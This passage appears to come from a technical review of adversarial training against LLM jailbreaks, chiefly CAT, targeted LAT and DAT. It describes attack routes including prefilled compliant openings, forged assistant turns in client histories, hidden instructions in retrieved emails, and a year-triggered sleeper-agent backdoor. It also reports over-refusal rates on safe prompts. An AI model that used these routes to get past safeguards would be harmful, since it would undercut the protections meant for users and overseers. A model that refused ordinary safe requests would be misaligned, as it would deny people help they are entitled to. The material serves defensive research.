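The first premise, that the attacker chooses only the prompt, depends on how people access the model. Many use an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software, called the client, send text to the model and receive its replies. The client often controls more of the text than a person at a chat window does.

| Setting | Who writes the text before the response | Who writes the response | Does the attacker choose only the prompt? |
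|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | The user, with markers and standing instructions from the provider | The model | Yes |
| Prefilling | The client | The client writes the opening and the model continues | No |
| History sent by the client | The client, including the model's supposed earlier replies | The model | Yes |
| Tools and retrieved text | The user, the model in earlier steps, and outside sources such as websites | The model | Yes, and often only a small part of it |
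| Encrypted reasoning | The user or the client | The model, including the reasoning | Yes |
| Reasoning that the client may write | The client | The client writes the reasoning and the opening, and the model continues | No |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | The model, or whoever runs it | No |

In hosted chat, the premise holds, but the mask lets the simulated attacker change too much. Providers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. With causal attention, nothing the user types can change the activations of earlier text, so developers who train with a system prompt and perturb it along with the request simulate something no user can do. An attacker can still affect the activations of the markers after the request without writing the markers, because those activations depend on the user's words through attention.

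Some APIs let the client write the first words of the response, which is called prefilling. According to *Create a Message*, Anthropic's API reference for the Claude models, a client does this by ending its list of messages with one in the assistant's role, and the model continues from the last word. Huawei Cloud, which hosts models made by other companies, offered the same feature in August 2026. One of its two interfaces needs two settings, one to keep the last message open and one to stop the software from adding a marker for a new turn.

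Prefilled words come after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, at positions the mask leaves unperturbed, so the first premise fails. But a client that prefills a response can only choose its words and cannot set activations directly. The closest match in training is a response that begins with those words and then turns into a refusal, which would prepare the model for prefilling more directly than adding perturbations at response positions.

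Providers differ on prefilling, and Anthropic has changed its rules. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles and enforcing a format. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, those two models reject any request that contains a prefilled response, as Claude Fable 5 already did. Anthropic advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

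The Chinese developer DeepSeek still allows prefilling. Its *Chat Completions API* includes a test feature that forces the model to begin its answer with text from the client. OpenAI's position is less clear. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a thread on its developer forum from the time of GPT-4o, a user said that OpenAI had never let clients continue a partly written response, but this account is old and unofficial.

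Clients can also restrict a response without writing any of it. Anthropic lets them require output in a given data format and, with some models, force a call to a particular tool. The model still generates the tokens, but from a narrower range. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Fable 5 accepted forced tool calls, but Fable 5.1 does not.

**Conversation histories.** A model keeps no memory between requests, so the earlier turns have to be sent again each time. In a chat service, the provider's software does this. Through an API, the client often does, and it can write the assistant's turns as well as the user's. OpenAI describes building up a past conversation this way in its guide to conversation state. In its reference for adding messages to a stored conversation, OpenAI states that messages in the assistant's role "are presumed to have been generated by the model". A client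 can therefore send a conversation in which the model appears to have agreed to something when it did not.

Such a history comes before the new response, so it lies entirely at prompt positions and the first premise still holds. The second premise holds only for the latest response. Each example used in targeted LAT contains a single harmful request, so the perturbed prompts include no earlier replies, real or invented. If developers trained on longer conversations, the mask would cover those replies too.

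Anthropic now restricts some changes to a conversation's history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API returns an error if a client sends back the model's earlier reasoning with a system prompt, tools or messages that differ from those that produced it. The rule applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Its purpose is to stop other developers from using Claude's reasoning to train their own models. A client can still invent a reply by having the reasoning removed and sending the altered conversation without it.

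**Tool outputs and retrieved text.** An AI agent may read web pages, files or emails. Anthropic has the client run many of these tools and return the results in a message in the user's role, so the results are also at prompt positions. The attacker may be the author of a web page, and the user may be the victim. Suppose a 2,000-token prompt includes an email with 50 tokens of hidden instructions. A mask that covers the whole prompt lets the simulated attacker perturb 40 times as many positions as the real attacker wrote, including the user's honest request.

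A closer match would perturb only the tokens that the attacker wrote. Chen and colleagues did something like this in their work on prompt injection by putting their trainable vectors inside the hidden instructions. An agent also calls a tool, reads the result, and calls another, so its own words end up between pieces of outside text. No single point then separates the prompt from the response, so the mask has to depend on who wrote each token.

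Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model generates these tokens, so they belong to the response, and a jailbreak that affects the reasoning can also affect the answer that follows from it. Users of a hosted chat cannot write these tokens. Providers that return reasoning to clients often encrypt it, as Anthropic does and as OpenAI does by default, which should also make it hard for a client to insert its own reasoning.

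DeepSeek's API returns the model's reasoning as readable text. In a multi-turn example in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the client sends this reasoning back with the next question, and the API ignores it. But a client that uses DeepSeek's prefilling feature can write the reasoning for the last message as well as the start of the answer. Together, these may be much longer than the few opening words of an ordinary prefilled response.

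**Open weights.** Anyone who downloads a model's weights can write any part of the response, add vectors to the activations at any position, or retrain the model, so none of the limits in the argument apply. This is the only setting in which an attacker could perturb activations exactly as the inner loop does, at response positions as well as prompt positions. Resistance to such perturbations may still help little here, because the attacker can also change the weights that provide it.

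### Failures without an attacker

A model can also start a harmful response by chance. It usually samples each token at random according to its computed probabilities, so an unlikely opening will sometimes occur. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning its reply to the bomb request with "Sure", someone who sends the request 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing that opening at least once. The person has not disguised the request and may not be trying to attack the model.

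Sampling settings can make this more common. Xhonneux and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing these settings alone produced harmful answers. The best-known setting is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only options, and "Sorry" is 1,000 times as likely at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it is only about 32 times as likely, and the chance of "Sure" rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent. DeepSeek lets clients set the temperature from 0 to 2, but the setting has no effect when the model reasons before answering, as it does by default.

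Training with perturbations to the prompt can make a response less likely to open with a word like "Sure". But once that word has appeared, the prompt is the same as it would have been before a refusal. The only difference is a token in the response, which no perturbation of the prompt represents directly.

Backdoors fit the restriction better when their trigger is in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues discuss a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A user who mentions the date is not attacking the model, and whoever planted the backdoor did so during training and may have no part in the conversation. The trigger still works by changing the prompt's activations, so perturbing them can in principle imitate an unknown trigger, much as in Jermyn's proposal. If the trigger were a phrase in the model's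 own reasoning, perturbing the prompt's activations could imitate it only indirectly, through attention.

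## How well prompt-side training resists attacks made through the prompt

Most prompt-side perturbations don't match any prompt someone could type, so training against them helps only if the robustness carries over to real text. Several groups have tested this by attacking the trained models with text. Their experiments compare whole methods that differ in data, losses and settings, so none of them isolates the effect of perturbing only the prompt.

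### Early tests of CAT and targeted LAT

In CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the prompt's embeddings to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer loop trained the model to reply "Sorry, I can't do that". Cut-offs almost switched off the toward and away losses once they had fallen far enough. Seven out of eight training examples were ordinary, unperturbed conversations.

The researchers then attacked each model with 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves whole jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after CAT.

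| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Training made GCG much less effective against every model. The perturbations were probably responsible. A variant of CAT that used a preference loss cut GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70 to 17.5 per cent when trained with perturbations, but by only 2.5 points when trained without them.

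PAIR still worked well against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral, possibly because it can replace every word of the original request, while a GCG suffix leaves the request in place. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a similar weakness when they chatted with their models. The training requests were mostly commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and models that refused a command would sometimes answer the same request when it began "Could you please". With CAT, polite versions of the HarmBench requests succeeded 15 per cent of the time against Mistral and never against Zephyr.

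R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, was the main baseline. Zephyr trained with R2D2 resisted every GCG and AutoDAN attack, but PAIR succeeded on 40 or 60 per cent of requests (the text and the results table give different figures). The R2D2 model also answered only 42.5 per cent of 40 harmless requests worded like those in HarmBench, and refused "Tell me a story". Zephyr trained with CAT answered nearly all of the 40 requests, but Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT answered only 65 per cent. A full R2D2 run took 165.6 million forward and backward passes, about 700 times as many as the 234,000 for CAT.

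Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar reduction in compute with targeted LAT. On Llama 2, it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. It also resisted attacks better on average than refusal training with embedding perturbations alone, which suggests that perturbing deeper layers helped.

The Llama 3 experiments compared prompt-side training only with refusal training without attacks. The figures below are percentages, and those for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

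| Measure | Original Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of plain requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success of AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Success of many-shot prompts with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
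| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

AutoPrompt is an older search over tokens, and a many-shot prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying. Refusal training alone stopped most of the attacks that search over tokens, so the perturbations made the largest difference against PAIR. The attacks' true success rates may be lower than measured, because the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader counted as harmful were not. But they also found some prompts by hand that got past the model.

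### Training on a wider range of prompts

Those handwritten prompts point to a weakness that a better inner loop would not fix. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why an adversarially trained model may fail on a new prompt. The inner loop may have missed the worst perturbation of a training prompt, or the new prompt may be unlike anything in the training set. CAT and LAT address only the first problem. For example, a model trained on present-tense commands may not have been trained to refuse anything like the ordinary past-tense question "How did people make bombs?"

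Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both. It starts with a harmful response and uses a diffusion language model to generate prompts that might have led to it. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can keep the response fixed and fill in the prompt before it. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it generates text from left to right.

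Hu and colleagues had the diffusion model LLaDA write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They tried each prompt on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful answers, 1,600 in total. They then trained the model on these prompts with a version of CAT, perturbing each prompt's embeddings. They removed CAT's cut-offs and set the budget so high that only the number of inner steps limited the perturbation. They used 20 steps for Llama 3 and 40 for Qwen2.5.

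They also prove a bound on what the generated prompts can miss. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the worst-case loss averaged over the natural prompts for harmful responses, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2MD,$$

where $D$ measures how far the two distributions of prompts differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With $M=5$ and $D=0.1$, the averages differ by at most 1. The bound shows why a more faithful generator should help, but it gives no figure for the real system, because nobody knows $D$. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes their distribution, which the theorem does not take into account.

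The experiments give more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each half of the method separately and with both together, then attacked the resulting models using 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. The last column gives the percentage of behaviours for which at least one attack worked, counting two attacks that the table omits.

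| Diffusion prompts | Embedding perturbations | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| No | Yes (CAT) | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Yes | Yes (DAT) | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

On their own, embedding perturbations stopped Best-of-N but barely affected Inpainting, and the diffusion prompts did the reverse. The CAT model in this comparison had the same loss and budget changes as DAT, so the difference between them comes mostly from the prompts. Both perturb only prompt positions, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of perturbing the response.

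The quality of the added prompts mattered as well as their number. Using 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of one cut Inpainting's success rate from 54 to 22 per cent. When those 16 were the least effective out of each 1,000, the rate was 61 per cent, higher than with a single effective prompt.

Adding text attacks to the training did not have the same effect. MixAT, an earlier method, trains on GCG suffixes as well as embedding perturbations, but Inpainting still succeeded against it on 77 per cent of behaviours. An attacker could type GCG suffixes, so training on prompts that can be typed was apparently not enough. However, each suffix is usually fitted to one model, and the request it is added to stays unchanged.

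This evidence favours DAT in one respect, because DAT was trained on the type of attack that separates it most from the other methods. The inpainting prompts come from the same kind of generator as its training prompts, though for different behaviours. Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that these prompts reveal general weaknesses, since they worked on other models much more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did and were more varied. But the main comparison does not include translated or past-tense requests, the two examples that motivated the method.

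### The October 2026 retest

Another group, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), later retested the released models as baselines for their own method in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. They attacked the Llama 3 8B versions with the same 100 JailbreakBench behaviours and measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

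| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Inpainting | At least one attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 11 | 56 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 96 | 52.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 48 | 59 | 14 | 92 | 98 | 79.2 |
| DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |

At least one attack succeeded against LAT on 96 of the 100 behaviours, compared with 47 for DAT. This measure is demanding because the attacker gets more than 3,000 attempts at each behaviour and needs only one success. It is a good way to assess the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but a model that fails this test may still refuse almost every individual attempt.

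Inpainting accounts for much of the gap. The figures in the table imply that the other attacks broke LAT on 56 to 71 behaviours and DAT on 38 to 40. Without inpainting, DAT's lead would shrink from 49 behaviours to between 16 and 33. Most of that remaining lead would come from PAIR, which broke LAT on 56 behaviours and DAT on 38. PAIR's prompts do not come from a diffusion model, so DAT's advantage extends beyond the kind of prompt it trained on.

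PAIR is also the attack whose results vary most between studies. In February, Hu and colleagues measured its success at 15 per cent against the released LAT model and 8 per cent against DAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that their implementation of PAIR was much stronger, and its success against the original Llama 3 also rose, from 30 to 70 per cent. The 3.3 per cent that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for LAT therefore partly reflects the strength of their version of PAIR. DAT did better than LAT in both 2026 tests, but neither test gives a rate that would hold against a stronger attack.

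Both methods made models more robust but also increased over-refusal. In the October test, the LAT model answered more of the safe prompts than the DAT model, but in February it answered slightly fewer, 44.4 per cent against 46.4. The two methods seem to over-refuse about equally, and DAT's better coverage did not solve the problem. Circuit breakers, which change how a model represents harmful responses, barely reduced compliance with safe prompts, but Hu and colleagues point out that the circuit breakers' training data included XSTest.

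These results look very different from the 99.8 per cent compliance in the original LAT paper. XSTest is harder, since its prompts are meant to look suspicious. The method of counting refusals may also matter. Sheshadri and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, whereas Akhondzadeh and colleagues had a language model judge them and classed 115 of LAT's 117 refusals as indirect. A search for stock phrases could miss many of those. DAT mostly refused outright, and it gave the same word-for-word answer to harmful questions in 99.7 per cent of 100,000 samples.

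LAT perturbed the positions that an attacker controls and still failed on 92 per cent of behaviours under Inpainting. DAT also perturbed only the prompt and did far better, so perturbing the right positions is not enough to cover the prompts that people might write. The whole gap cannot be attributed to coverage from the retest alone, because the two released models also differ in their layers, budgets, refusals and harmful examples. The February comparison of CAT with DAT kept most of these fixed, which makes coverage the most likely explanation.

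### A theory of transfer from embeddings to text

It remains puzzling that training with perturbed embeddings helps a model resist text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study why in a model simple enough to solve. In-context learning is the ability to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. Here the prompt contains $N$ solved examples, each a vector $x_i$ with the answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, where $w$ is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict the answer for a new vector $x_q$.

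The model has one attention layer, without the softmax that ordinary attention uses to weight positions. Before it comes a trainable matrix $W$, which turns each $x_i$ into an embedding $Wx_i$. During training, the inner loop adds a vector of length at most $\epsilon$ to the embedding of each example. At test time, the attacker instead alters the last $M$ examples themselves, by at most $\rho$ each, in imitation of a suffix attack. Fu and Wang prove that the expected worst-case error $R$ then satisfies

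$$R\le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Raising $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, so training against larger embedding perturbations gives a better guarantee against altered inputs.

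The one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose that $W$ multiplies every input by $s$, the inputs have variance 1 and there are many examples. The formula for the trained model then reduces to

$$\hat{y}_q \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2+\epsilon^2}\; w\,x_q.$$

Without perturbations, the model gives the correct value. With $\epsilon=s$ it gives half the correct value, and with $\epsilon=3s$ a tenth. The model becomes harder to mislead because it relies less on the examples. In the extreme it answers zero to everything, much as an overtrained chat model refuses everything. Only the ratio of $\epsilon$ to $s$ matters, so a model whose embeddings grew during training could cancel out the effect of a larger $\epsilon$.

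The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that the weights start from a special symmetric arrangement, and that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The most important assumption for chat models is that inputs are continuous and have at least as many dimensions as their embeddings. In one dimension, where the embedding multiplies the input by $s$, adding $\delta$ to the embedding has the same effect as adding $\delta/s$ to the input. More generally, if no singular value of the embedding matrix is zero, every perturbed embedding corresponds to some possible input. With tokens, almost no perturbed embedding corresponds to any text. The theory therefore explains why robustness carries over when such inputs exist, but not why it also does when they don't. It also cannot compare prompt and response perturbations, because the model it analyses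 outputs a single number.

The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty to CAT that makes the embedding matrix's singular values more equal. In their tests on six chat models, ordinary CAT cut PAIR's average success rate from 21–64 per cent to 4–15 per cent, but it also made the models' answers worse. Mistral's win rate against an older model, for example, fell from 91 to 16 per cent.

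The penalty gave mixed results. On Llama 2, PAIR's success fell further, from 13.4 to 4.6 per cent, at nearly the same win rate. On Vicuna, the win rate rose from 37 to 65 per cent, but PAIR's success doubled to 16 per cent. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 46 to 30 per cent with little gain in robustness. The new runs also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and this change alone could have raised Vicuna's win rate. Changing the strength of the penalty made no consistent difference, so these results support the theory only weakly.

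### Which prompt positions to protect

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers some evidence about positions within the prompt. He, Lin and colleagues trained language models to label text, for example to decide whether a film review is positive. The attacker adds a suffix that changes the label. The model writes no response, so every position belongs to the input.

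On the film reviews, LAT resisted GCG better than the other methods did. On Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time against LAT, 8 per cent against CAT and 58 per cent against R2D2. LAT also came first on two smaller models. However, the LAT runs updated all the weights and the CAT runs updated less than 1 per cent of them, so these results do not show that hidden layers are better places to perturb than embeddings.

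To save computation, He and colleagues then froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction is low-rank, meaning that it can change the activations in only a few directions. In a small model, GCG still succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they corrected only the last token, from which the classifier reads its label. Correcting the last 20 tokens brought this down to 26 per cent.

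Attention explains the difference. In the next layer, the last position $T$ receives a weighted sum of information from all earlier positions. If the attack has changed the vector at position $t$ by $\Delta_t$ and nothing has corrected it, the sum includes the extra term

$$\alpha_{T,t}\,W_V\,\Delta_t,$$

where $\alpha_{T,t}$ is the attention that $T$ pays to $t$ and $W_V$ is the matrix that attention applies to each vector. A correction at $T$ in the layer below comes too early to remove this term.

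The same mechanism operates in a chat model, which suggests that training should not focus only on the last prompt position, even though a perturbation there acts most directly on the first word of the response. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because in He and colleagues' formulas the same window of tokens determines both where training adds perturbations and where the correction applies. The improvement from 61 to 26 per cent could therefore come from either.

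## What stays untrained once a response has begun

A model can resist every attack in the October retest by always opening with a refusal, regardless of how it would continue after a different opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who ran the retest, therefore distinguish two abilities. Safe entry means starting a response with a refusal. Recovery means returning to a refusal after the response has begun to comply, as in "Sure, here's how. Actually, I can't help with that." A compliant opening can come from a jailbreak, an unlucky sample, or a client that prefills the response where the API allows it.

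### The probability of recovery

Let $w$ stand for the words already in the response, and let $r(x,w)$ be the probability that the finished response to the prompt $x$ explicitly refuses the request. The model extends $w$ one token at a time, so

$$r(x,w)=\sum_{v} P(v\mid x,w)\; r(x,\,w\oplus v),$$

where $w\oplus v$ is the opening with the token $v$ added. Each term multiplies the chance of choosing a token by the chance of eventually refusing after that choice. For a finished response, $r$ is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it does not. When $w$ is a compliant opening, $r(x,w)$ is the recovery probability.

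Suppose a model answers the bomb request with "Sorry" 99 per cent of the time and "Sure" 1 per cent of the time, and always refuses after "Sorry". After "Sure", it writes "here's" 90 per cent of the time and then never refuses. The other 10 per cent of the time it writes "but", and then refuses in half the cases. Its chance of recovering from "Sure" is

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 0.5=0.05,$$

and its chance of refusing from the start is

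$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0.05=0.9905.$$

If training raised the recovery probability from 5 to 95 per cent, the overall refusal rate would rise only from 99.05 to 99.95 per cent. A test with 100 requests would probably not detect the difference. A test that prefilled "Sure" would detect it easily, because responses without a refusal would fall from about 95 in 100 to about 5.

Recovery also matters when the attacker can write only the prompt. Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance that a response starts with "Sure" to 60 per cent and changes nothing else. The model then refuses 43 per cent of the time if its recovery probability is 5 per cent, and 97 per cent of the time if it is 95 per cent. Recovery also helps against repeated sampling. If someone sends the plain request 1,000 times, the model with weak recovery will almost certainly fail to refuse at least once, while the chance of any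 such failure is 39 per cent for the model with strong recovery.

### What training on fixed responses leaves open

Targeted LAT, CAT and DAT all train on fixed responses. If the refusal is "Sorry, I cannot", the toward loss depends on the model's next-token probabilities at the start, after "Sorry", and after "Sorry, I". If the harmful response is "Sure, here's how", the away loss depends on the probabilities at the start, after "Sure", and after "Sure, here's". Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove two propositions about what such losses leave undetermined.

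Proposition 1 concerns openings that appear in neither response, such as "Of course". Two models could have identical probabilities everywhere except after "Of course", where one always refuses and the other always gives a harmful answer. The training loss does not depend on what follows "Of course", so both models have the same loss, although their recovery probabilities are 1 and 0. Their refusal rates from the start differ only by the probability of opening with "Of course". If that is 0.2 per cent, ordinary testing would have to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

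Proposition 2 extends the result to the harmful response itself. After "Sure, here's", the away loss penalises only the next word of the fixed response, "how". A model that always continues with "why I can't help with that" minimises this penalty, and so does one that always continues with "a guide", but only the first recovers.

The gradient of the away loss gives some reason to expect "a guide". If "how" has probability $p$, the loss $-\log(1-p)$ pushes its logit down with a strength of $p$. It pushes the logit of every other token $k$ up with a strength of

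$$\frac{p\,p_k}{1-p},$$

where $p_k$ is that token's current probability. If "how" has a probability of 0.9, "a" 0.09 and "why" 0.001, the upward push on "a" is 90 times as strong as the push on "why". Considered at this one position, the away loss therefore tends to replace a compliant word with the next most likely word, which will often be compliant too.

Both propositions assume that next-token probabilities after different openings can vary independently. Real networks do not satisfy this assumption, because the same weights compute all the probabilities. A training step that makes "Sorry" more likely at the start may also make a refusal more likely after "Of course". The resistance of CAT and LAT models to text attacks shows that training on one harmful request can affect the model's answer to another, and that training on a perturbed prompt can affect its answer to a typed one. Taken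 literally, the assumption would rule out both effects.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues state explicitly that their propositions describe what the training objective determines and do not address how a network generalises. The propositions show that training on fixed responses does not guarantee recovery, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model recovers.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

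Ordinary safety training gives a reason to expect weak recovery even before adversarial training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

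Opening with a refusal strongly affects the rest of a response. When Qi and colleagues made base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. Neither model had been through safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that such an apology is seldom followed by the thing refused. Training could therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than its first few words.

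To test whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers gave each pair of models the same harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than deep in the answer, where the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did. As the researchers prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent.

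Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that models learn from. People who write example responses have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses, scores text that the model generates. A model that opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000 gets feedback on a compliant opening only once, so it has little chance to learn what to do after one.

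Prefilling still works on more recent open models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 47.6 per cent with one automatic judge and 61.3 per cent with a larger version of it, so the figures depend considerably on the judge.

Qi and colleagues' diagnosis only partly applies to targeted LAT, because the away loss gives the model some feedback deep inside a harmful answer.

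### A DAT model after a compliant opening

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested recovery in Qwen2.5-14B trained with DAT, Hu and colleagues' method of perturbing the embeddings of a wide range of prompts. They collected 59 harmful answers that the original Qwen model had given to 30 requests, choosing long answers that showed no early sign of hesitation. They prefilled between 0 and 16 tokens of each answer and sampled eight continuations of up to 256 tokens.

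Each continuation fell into one of five groups. It counted as compliance if a judge model scored it as harmful, and as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I can't". The rest stopped within eight tokens, repeated themselves in a loop, or deflected the request with coherent text that was neither harmful nor an explicit refusal.

With nothing prefilled, the DAT model almost always refused. By eight prefilled tokens, its direct refusals had disappeared, but it complied in only a minority of cases. Most continuations broke down, either stopping almost at once or meaninglessly repeating a token, in one case the Chinese word for "why".

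A DAT-trained Llama 3 8B did somewhat better, explicitly refusing 16 per cent of the time and complying 9 per cent of the time after eight prefilled tokens. Broken output again replaced most of the lost refusals. Both tests used requests that the original model had already answered harmfully, so these rates would not hold for harmful requests in general.

These models resisted the attack in the sense that a broken continuation gives the attacker nothing useful, but they did not recover. Counting only harmful answers would have made them look fairly robust to prefilling and hidden the loss of refusals. The outcome also fits Proposition 2, because a training loss that only makes certain words less likely can be low even when the model writes nonsense.

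The same models' refusals had become concentrated on a single wording. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured this by scoring a fixed set of texts as replies to 26 harmful requests. For each text, they averaged the log-probability per token over at most the first 16 tokens and subtracted the original model's score. An increase of 1 makes each token about 2.7 times as likely on average.

| Model | Its own most common refusals | Other models' common refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
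|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Llama 3 8B after DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B after one round of refusal training on text attacks | +0.63 | −0.35 | −0.48 | −0.60 |

DAT made harmful answers far less likely, as intended, but it also suppressed every kind of refusal except the model's usual one, which in Qwen was "Sorry, I can't do that." Other models' refusals became about $10^{14}$ times less likely per token. This suppression may help explain the broken output, because "Sorry, I can't do that" is an awkward way to continue a half-written answer, and more natural ways to switch to a refusal may have become almost as unlikely as the harmful text. This is a conjecture, since the researchers scored refusals only at the start of a response, not after a compliant opening.

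DAT perturbs embeddings, so neither experiment tests LAT. There is evidence that LAT does not share DAT's narrow range of answers. The October retest drew 100,000 samples from each Llama 3 model, and the DAT model produced 161 different answers while the LAT model produced 93,916. LAT's most common answer made up 0.78 per cent of its samples.

The choice of refusals probably matters more here than the choice of layer to perturb. The sentence that the DAT-trained Qwen produces most often is the target that Xhonneux and colleagues used in CAT, on which DAT builds. Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained LAT on refusals that another model wrote separately for each request. The last row of the table also supports this, since training on fixed refusals produced a weak version of the pattern without perturbing embeddings or hidden layers.

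### Prefilling attacks on LAT models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against prefilling, an attack made through the response. Prefilling succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time on the original Llama 3 8B and 13.5 per cent of the time after refusal training without perturbations. Adding embedding and latent perturbations roughly halved the latter rate, to 6.8 per cent, even though they were applied only at prompt positions.

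However, refusal training accounts for 35.3 of the 42 percentage points, and the perturbations for 6.7. Both versions use the toward and away losses, so most of the gain came with losses on response tokens, without any perturbations. The 6.7-point gain is probably real, since it is about two and a half times its standard error, but it is based on three training runs of each kind.

Tests of embedding perturbations on Llama 2 gave similar evidence. Prefilling succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time against the original model and 4.3 per cent after refusal training with perturbed embeddings. Under a more lenient automatic grader, the rates were much higher, at 59.4 and 14.6 per cent, but the improvement was still large.

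Sheshadri and colleagues also tried untargeted perturbations on Llama 3. The resulting models resisted most attacks about as well as those trained with targeted LAT, but did much worse against prefilling and GCG.

A targeted attack may give the outer loop more to correct at the positions that prefilling exploits, because the gradient of the away loss pushes a harmful token down more strongly when that token is more likely. If an attack raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the downward push becomes eight times as strong. A targeted attack tries to raise the probability of every token in the harmful response, including those near the end, while an untargeted attack may leave many of them unlikely.

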